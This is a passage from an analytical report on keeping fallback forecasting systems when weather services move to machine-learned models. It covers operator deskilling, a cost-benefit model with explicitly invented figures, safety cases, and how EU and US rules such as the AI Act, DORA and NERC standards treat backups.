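Another inexpensive candidate is the previous version of the learned model, which would protect against a bad upgrade. It too needs maintenance. In ECMWF's hybrid experiments, forecasts were up to 10% better when the learned component was trained on analyses through 2023 rather than through 2020. *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* doesn't separate the benefit of newer data from that of more data, but in either case the older version would be weaker.

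Borrowing another institution's forecast costs little and can bring in a model with different faults. The borrower has to set up the data link beforehand and fit its river model to the other centre's rainfall forecasts, which may be consistently too heavy or too light in the borrower's valleys. The borrower also can't control whether the other centre changes or retires the model. If every small service plans to borrow from ECMWF, a fault in ECMWF's forecast would affect all of their fallbacks at once.

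Simple rules can be competitive with learned models. The US National Hurricane Center measures its models against a baseline called OCD5, which predicts a storm's future from its current state and the behaviour of past storms. Forecasters call it a "no-skill" baseline because a useful model should beat it. Local 10 reported that in 2025 ECMWF's learned model had smaller track errors than the Center's official forecast, but its intensity forecasts were no better than OCD5's. Someone who used the model only for intensity could therefore have switched to OCD5 without losing accuracy on average.

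For floods, a fallback rule might convert the level at an upstream gauge into an expected level at a town downstream. The calculation takes seconds and doesn't depend on the weather model. But it works only once the water has reached the gauge, so an engineer who needs 36 hours to empty a reservoir may get only 24 hours' warning.

### Skills that fade without practice

Every fallback depends on people, if only to decide when to use it. Bainbridge wrote about factories and aircraft cockpits, where designers automated the normal work and left the operator to take over when something went wrong. She argued that operators who spend years watching a machine lose the skills they need to take over, and that handling a fault requires more skill than usual.

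She was equally concerned about operators' knowledge. People remember what they use often, and they learn how a system behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. The first operators of an automated plant had usually run it by hand and could draw on that experience, but their successors couldn't. In forecasting, people who spent decades comparing physics-based models are now judging learned ones. Someone hired in 2035 might never have made a forecast without a learned model.

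An operator also needs to know what is happening at the moment of takeover. Bainbridge noted that people who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A forecaster whose main model fails at 3 a.m. would also need time to study the satellite images before making a good decision.

Her argument applies less strongly to weather forecasting than to a cockpit, because forecasters usually have hours instead of seconds to respond, and the next day's weather gives them regular feedback. But one of her points fits learned models very well. If a service adopted a model because it forecasts better than people do, those people will struggle to tell when to overrule it.

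Some data come from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without it in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

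Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The odds of detecting an adenoma were still 31% lower after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for differences between the patients.

That doesn't prove the software caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier and the patients different. The centres with the highest rates at the start also had the largest falls, which can happen by chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

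Detection was also low on days when doctors used the software, which adds to the doubt. They found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before the software was introduced. In an earlier trial, detection was about a fifth higher with this software. Something therefore seems to have lowered detection both with and without the software, which could be fading skill or a heavier workload.

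Three months is also a short time for a doctor with decades of experience to forget much. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to such software become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the problem is attention, which might recover sooner than lost knowledge would. At another centre, which put similar software in half its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023, doctors didn't get worse at detection. Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish study, told Scientific American that the effect needed more research and that there was "no established solution against deskilling right now".

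Bainbridge suggested having operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. She thought training should teach general strategies, because nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of. She also expected the most reliable systems to need the most training, because their operators get the least practice.

### What human forecasters add now

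Hurricane forecasting has the clearest figures on this. In 2025 the National Hurricane Center found that its official track forecasts were generally more accurate than most physics-based models and most combinations of models, although Google DeepMind's model was slightly better at short range. The center's forecasters also improved on the models' predictions of rapid strengthening, which is among the most dangerous changes in a hurricane.

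The models disagreed widely on Hurricane Melissa because only weak winds were steering the storm. The official forecast's average five-day error was about half the 2020–24 average, according to NOAA, and the forecast beat nearly every model. But DeepMind's model did at least as well, and its lead in predicting tracks in 2026 suggests that human forecasters have mostly lost their advantage over the best model at that task.

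None of this shows how well the forecasters would do without DeepMind's model. They could see its output when they made the official forecasts, so the scores combine their contribution with the model's. The Center could find out by having a second forecaster use only the other models during some shifts, and scoring the results. This would also give forecasters the regular practice that Bainbridge recommended. The experimental forecasts wouldn't need to be published.

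People may also find it harder to correct a learned model than a physics-based one. Before Hurricane Sandy in 2012, ECMWF's model predicted that the storm would turn towards the US coast and NOAA's didn't. According to a 2024 Scientific American article, forecasters could examine both models and work out that ECMWF's represented the storm's rotation better. With a learned model, they could examine only millions of fitted numbers. Experience of when the model tends to go wrong can partly make up for this, but it takes years to collect and may no longer apply after the model is retrained.

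### What a fallback is worth

A simple formula gives a fallback's yearly value:

value = failures per year × share caught in time × loss avoided per failure

A fallback is worth having if the losses it is expected to prevent each year exceed its yearly cost, including the cost of false alarms. The losses counted should include those of everyone who uses the forecast, not just the weather service's.

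All the figures in the following example are invented. Suppose the main system stops once every two years at a bad moment. A full-scale physics-based fallback replaces it in time in 90% of cases and avoids $4 million of losses each time. Once in ten years, the main system also produces a dangerously wrong forecast. Staff notice in 30% of those cases, and using the fallback then avoids $100 million of losses. The total value is:

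(0.5 × 0.9 × $4 million) + (0.1 × 0.3 × $100 million) = $4.8 million a year

If the full-scale model costs $4 million a year to run, it is barely worth keeping. Suppose a coarse version provides 80% of the benefit for $1 million. A cold standby costs $500,000 and starts in time for 40% of the stops, but it doesn't help staff catch wrong forecasts, because they have no second forecast to compare while it is off.

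If the fallback shares the cause of some failures, it has no value on those occasions. With *c* as the shared fraction, the formula becomes:

value = failures per year × (1 − c) × share caught in time × loss avoided per failure

The last column of the table sets *c* at one half. Figures are in millions of dollars a year.

| Fallback | Value | Cost | Net benefit | Net benefit if c = 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
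| Full-scale model | 4.8 | 4.0 | 0.8 | −1.6 |
| Coarse model | 3.8 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Cold standby | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

A full-scale model that shares half of its failures with the main system isn't worth its cost here, but the coarse one still is. How often staff catch wrong forecasts matters just as much. A better alarm that raised the share they catch from 30% to 60% would add $3 million a year to the full-scale model's value.

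The number of failures per year is the weak point in this estimate, because no service has relied on learned models long enough to measure it. It can be more useful to calculate how often failures would have to happen for the fallback to pay for itself, since managers can debate whether that rate is plausible without knowing the exact one. On these figures, the coarse model avoids an average loss of $24 million for each dangerously wrong forecast. It would pay for itself if such a forecast happened only once in 24 years, even if the main system never stopped.

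### A safety case for switching off the old model

Before retiring a physics-based model, a service could write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case covers only that use, so one written for forecasting everyday temperatures doesn't cover floods. The table lists what the safety case would have to establish.

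| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The new system forecasts each hazard well enough | Misses and false alarms for each hazard, region and range, from live forecasts |
| The remaining systems fail on different occasions | Counts of joint misses, and a map of shared data, computers and suppliers |
| Everything the new system needs will continue | A funded plan for data assimilation, future retraining and other dependent products |
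| The fallback takes over in time | Unannounced drills, timed until a user can act on the forecast |
| Staff can work without the main system | Scored practice forecasts by the people on the rota |
| The service can reverse the decision | A successful restart after months of shutdown, with a named team and a time limit |

An overall score can't support the first claim because, as Biegert and colleagues point out, the better kind of model can change with the weather variable, the region and the period. They also warn that a learned model has an unfair advantage if it is scored on the measure it was trained to minimise, or if it starts from a reanalysis, which may contain observations that weren't available when a live forecast would have begun. The service should therefore start both models from live analyses and choose a score that reflects its users' losses.

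ECMWF's hybrid shows why it is useful to break down results by weather type, terrain and season. Its developers scored temperatures above 35 °C and below −10 °C, strong winds, and days with more than 30 mm of rain, and separated the results by terrain. Errors for extreme temperatures fell by up to 9% compared with the ordinary IFS. For heavy rain, the hybrid was up to 5% better in hills and mountains in summer but slightly worse in winter, though the winter result could be due to chance. A yearly average could hide this possible weakness from an agency that deals with winter floods. The developers urge caution about the results, even though each is based on at least 1,000 readings.

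Drills need to be frequent to give strong evidence that the fallback works. If a switchover works in three drills out of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. Twelve successes out of twelve lower that limit to 22%, and 60 out of 60 lower it to 5%. Reaching 60 would take 60 years with an annual exercise, but a service could switch one region to the fallback for a few hours every week. The drill should end with the flood agency reading the forecast and choosing which gates to close, because the weather service might deliver a perfect file that the agency's software can't open.

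It is easy to claim on paper that a retired model can be restarted, so the service should test this. It should shut the old model down for six months, then ask the people who would be responsible for restarting it to do so, without help from anyone about to retire. It should also decide in advance what would trigger a restart, such as a certain number of missed storms in one winter, so that the people who approved the closure aren't left to judge whether it was a mistake.

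If the evidence for one claim is weak, the service may still be able to retire part of the old model. It could, for instance, stop using the model for heat and keep a regional version for wind and heavy rain. But if nobody can show that the remaining systems fail on different occasions, or that data assimilation will continue, the model should keep running.

### Whether the money would do more good elsewhere

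A serious objection to keeping an inferior model as a fallback is that the same money could buy more weather balloons or a better learned model, which would improve forecasts every day instead of once in ten years. To continue the invented example, suppose ordinary forecast errors cost a country $1 billion a year. If $4 million of new observations reduced those losses by 1%, they would save $10 million, twice as much as the full-scale fallback would.

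New observations can also help staff notice a wrong forecast. A second model can't fill a gap in the inputs it shares with the first, so a service that is losing its weather balloons should probably restore them before it pays for a second full-scale ensemble.

However, a smaller fallback is usually an option too. In the example, the first $1 million buys a coarse model worth $3.8 million a year. Spending the other $3 million on a full-scale fallback adds only $1 million a year, so that money is better spent on balloons. Better observations also don't help the engineer if the only model stops running, and making the main system more accurate doesn't help the engineer detect its rare failures.

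The old model can also be improved. ECMWF's hybrid gains up to 12 to 18 hours of forecast skill over the ordinary IFS outside the tropics, and up to a day and a half in the tropics. It roughly matches the AIFS's large-scale skill outside the tropics and avoids the AIFS's tendency to make tropical cyclones too weak. Its developers could still detect a harmful change to the physics with the nudging on, though the change affected upper-level winds and temperatures only about half as much as it did without nudging. Scientists could therefore keep improving the physics-based part.

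A service that used a hybrid every day would get better forecasts while keeping the physics code running and its staff practised in using it. If the learned model failed, the service could turn off the nudging and continue with physics alone. It would still have to pay for physics-based forecasts. It would also need a small run without nudging as a check, because a fault in the learned model passes into the hybrid. At low resolution, that check might cost a few per cent of the total.

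## What laws and standards require

The main European and American rules on AI and critical infrastructure don't clearly require anyone to keep a second forecast. Some do require backups for related facilities and systems, such as a grid operator's control room or a bank's computers.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating forecasts themselves. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* explains that these systems are classed as high-risk because a failure could endanger many people and disrupt ordinary economic life.

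### Whether a forecast is a safety component

Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), an AI system in critical infrastructure is high-risk only if it is a safety component, serves one of the listed sectors, and is used by an organisation that its government has formally designated as critical. The law firm McCann FitzGerald points out in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) that the same system falls outside this category if a company without that designation uses it.

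According to the Commission, demand forecasts fail the first condition. Its list of examples, *Critical Infrastructure*, excludes AI that forecasts energy demand to optimise a grid, because other systems handle the core safety functions. It also excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes, under human supervision. The Commission accepts that a fault in that system could affect the grid's stability and interrupt supply, but sees no direct link between the forecast and the harm.

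That reasoning depends heavily on the word "direct". At the Tennessee Valley Authority in December 2022, a low forecast might have caused a blackout, but only through staff decisions, power stations and neighbouring grids. The people in between are a safeguard only if they have another way to tell that the forecast is wrong.

A national weather service's global forecast is even further from the definition, because neither weather forecasting nor flood protection is a listed sector. But the Commission does count some predictive systems as high-risk, such as one that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water and one that connects live water levels to the management of locks for road traffic. A water company that used AI to predict a dangerous inflow and protect its dam might therefore come under the Act, though the rainfall forecast it took from ECMWF probably wouldn't.

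None of this is settled law. In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the Commission says that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The drafts date from May 2026, and in July the EU changed the definition they interpret. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component now meets the definition if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them.

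A demand forecast probably doesn't count as a safety component, although a lawyer could argue that it meets the test of dangerous failure because a bad one can leave people without heating in a freeze. The preamble to the new regulation states that the aim is to narrow the definition, and it excludes systems meant only to optimise performance or make a service more efficient. Recital 55 also describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. A fire alarm fits that description, but a demand forecast doesn't, because nobody can run a grid without one. Oddly, this means that the more an operator depends on a forecast, the less it looks like a safety component.

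### A backup can take a system out of the rules

The Commission wants people deciding whether an AI system is a safety component to consider whether a backup directly protects the infrastructure and could prevent the harm. This makes sense because a system is less dangerous if something else will catch its mistakes. It also gives operators a reason to keep the older system as a backup, because the new one may then avoid the high-risk duties.

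Once a system is exempt from the high-risk duties because it has a backup, those duties no longer give anyone a reason to maintain the backup. If the operator retires the backup two years later, the reason for the exemption is gone, and it isn't obvious who would notice. The system's provider determines its intended purpose and may not know what its customers have switched off. Regulators could fix this by requiring an operator that relied on a backup to tell them before retiring it.

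If a forecasting system counts as high-risk, Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires it to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Under the article, robustness "may be achieved" through redundancy, which "may include" backup or fail-safe plans, but a provider can choose another method.

A fail-safe plan may not help much in forecasting, because a reservoir engineer still needs a forecast after the system stops. Recital 75 of the EU AI Act uses the term for a mechanism that lets a system safely interrupt its own operation when something abnormal happens. Stopping is safe for an industrial robot, but when the British flight-plan program stopped as its designers intended, it disrupted travel for more than 700,000 passengers.

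Article 15 also requires providers to state a system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in its instructions. Buyers would find this useful, though they would learn little about the system's accuracy during floods from an average over ordinary days.

### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk duties for critical infrastructure were due to start on 2 August 2026. The July regulation moved them to 2 December 2027, because the technical standards and the national authorities weren't ready. By October 2026 only one of the standards, on quality management, had come out, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect another extension, since the new date doesn't depend on the standards being finished.

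McCann FitzGerald explains that systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but that those public authorities use must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption covers every copy of a model if at least one was on the market before the deadline.

It isn't clear whether regular retraining of a learned model counts as a significant design change. The regulation's preamble discusses design changes but doesn't mention retraining. ECMWF had to retrain its model when its analysis changed, because the old version would have given worse forecasts. If retraining counts, a utility has a reason to keep an outdated model. If it doesn't, a private company's model could stay exempt for many years while its behaviour changed with every version.

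### Stricter rules for banks

The EU also has a directive on the resilience of critical entities, which applies to designated organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, water and health. They must assess their risks, including their dependence on other sectors, and take measures to maintain or restore their service. These measures include business continuity plans and alternative supply chains. A power company must therefore plan for losing something it relies on, and a careful inspector might ask about its forecasts. But the duty concerns the supply of electricity, and the company decides how to meet it.

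Financial firms face much more specific requirements. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, stock exchanges and most other financial companies in the EU. Before a firm hands an important function to a technology supplier, it must consider how easily it could replace that supplier and whether it already relies on it for other things. The firm must also have a tested plan for leaving the supplier, and most firms must test their continuity plans at least once a year. If a firm restores backup data on its own systems, those systems must be physically and logically separate from the ones that failed.

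DORA also lets European supervisors oversee the suppliers that matter most to the financial system. The first list of these suppliers, in November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A bank that runs an important function on Google Cloud must be able to explain how it would stop using the service. NOAA hasn't publicly given a similar explanation for its weather models.

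Applying DORA's rules to weather forecasting would address only some of the risks, because they mainly cover computers, data and contracts. A weather service could run the same learned model at two cloud companies, switch between them without fault in every drill, and still get the same wrong forecast from both.

### The second control room

NERC's binding standard *EOP-008-2* requires North American grid operators to plan for losing their main control centre and to have a backup fully operating within two hours of the loss. The backup needs its own provision for data, communications, power and security. Organisations that oversee reliability across a wide area must have a second control centre, either their own or another organisation's, with certified staff, as NERC's 2016 draft set out. Companies that balance supply and demand or operate transmission lines can contract for the backup functions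 instead.

The standard also requires that the main and backup functions not depend on each other. Each operator must test its plan every year, including at least two continuous hours on the backup. An annual test is a modest requirement, but it means that people actually switch to the backup, which they don't do with most forecasting fallbacks.

A backup control centre protects an operator whose main building burns down or loses power. It does much less when the forecast is wrong, because both centres can use the same demand forecast from the same vendor. NERC requires a process for keeping the backup consistent with the main centre. That is sensible for network maps and lists of power stations, but it could also mean that both centres run the same faulty software. ERCOT blamed much of its forecast error in December 2022 on a software upgrade. Moving its staff to another centre with the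 same upgrade wouldn't have helped, but using a second vendor did.

### American policy and guidance on AI

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, applies to US federal agencies, including NOAA. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train the staff who operate it. They must also provide an appropriate fail-safe where practicable, but the memorandum doesn't require a second, independent system.

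NOAA could reasonably argue that its learned global model isn't high-impact today, because forecasters compare it with the physics-based GFS and many other models before issuing a warning. Retiring the GFS would weaken that argument, so, as in Europe, keeping the older model in use may help keep the new one out of the stricter category.

Private utilities have only non-binding guidance. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight partner agencies, together representing seven countries, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as the gates of a dam, so the guidance would apply more clearly to software that opens a gate than to a weather model in another country.

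CISA and its partners name over-reliance as a distinct risk, because operators may overlook problems that the AI misses and lose the skills to work without it. They suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other sources, such as separate temperature sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. They also want operators to consider whether an established tool already meets their needs before they buy a more complex AI system. SecureWorld's *NSA, CISA Guidance Demands a Secure-by-Design Approach for AI in OT* highlights the advice on manual overrides and fail-safe behaviour.

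CISA's advice is good and fits forecasting well. A reservoir engineer who compares the predicted river level with an upstream gauge is roughly following it. But the advice is voluntary, and its recommendation to consider established tools first covers the choice of a new system, which is made long before anyone proposes to switch off the old one.

### The World Meteorological Organization

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather, coordinates the exchange of forecasts between countries. In *AI for Seamless Numerical Weather-Climate Prediction*, a text from its Executive Council's 2024 session, it welcomed AI models as a way to give poorer countries access to forecasts they couldn't produce themselves. It also said that nobody yet knew how well these models forecast extreme events or how best to combine them with physics-based ones. Research since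 then has partly answered the question about extremes, especially for heat, but it is still unclear how best to combine the two kinds of model.

The WMO also designates certain centres to produce global forecasts for everyone else. Its manual for forecasting centres lists their core duties as preparing global analyses and forecasts, sharing them, publishing verification scores and describing their systems. Requiring an analysis gives data assimilation some protection, and the published scores and descriptions should help other countries notice when a centre changes its model. But the core duties don't include running a second model or keeping a physics-based one, even though many smaller weather services would lose their main forecast if a large centre failed.

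### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who is bound | Requires a fallback? | Requires independence? | Requires a test of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15, from December 2027 | Providers of high-risk AI, which probably excludes most forecasts | No, a backup is one option | No | No specific test |
| Critical entities directive | Organisations that governments designate | Continuity of the service, not of the forecast | Not specified | No set schedule |
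| DORA | EU financial firms | Yes, for technology | Partly, through separate systems and exit plans | Yes, usually every year |
| NERC backup standard | North American grid operators | Yes, for the control centre | Yes, but the software can be the same | Yes, every year |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | US federal agencies using high-impact AI | A fail-safe, where practicable | No | Tests of the AI, not of a fallback |
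| CISA guidance | Nobody | Advice only | Advice to check against other sources | Advice to train staff |
| WMO core duties | Designated global forecasting centres | No | No | No, only scores for the forecasts |

DORA and the NERC standard, the two rules that require regular tests, protect computers and control rooms but don't require a second source for the forecasts used there. Where a rule calls for independence, it means separate equipment or the ability to change supplier, so two copies of the same model could satisfy it. None of the seven rules requires evidence that the main system and its backup make different mistakes.

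None of these laws and standards requires approval before an older forecasting model is retired. A weather service could shut down its physics-based model while the utilities that rely on it still complied fully with their own rules. Regulators could require a safety case before such a closure, but they would first have to decide which of them is responsible, because the weather service, the cloud company and the grid operator usually answer to different regulators.

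Grid operators already test their backup control centres by running from them for at least two hours a year. A smaller, easier change would be for NERC to ask them to schedule the next day's power stations during that test using only their second forecast, then compare the result with the schedule they would otherwise have made. Any operator without a second forecast would discover this during a planned test, on a quiet day it had chosen.
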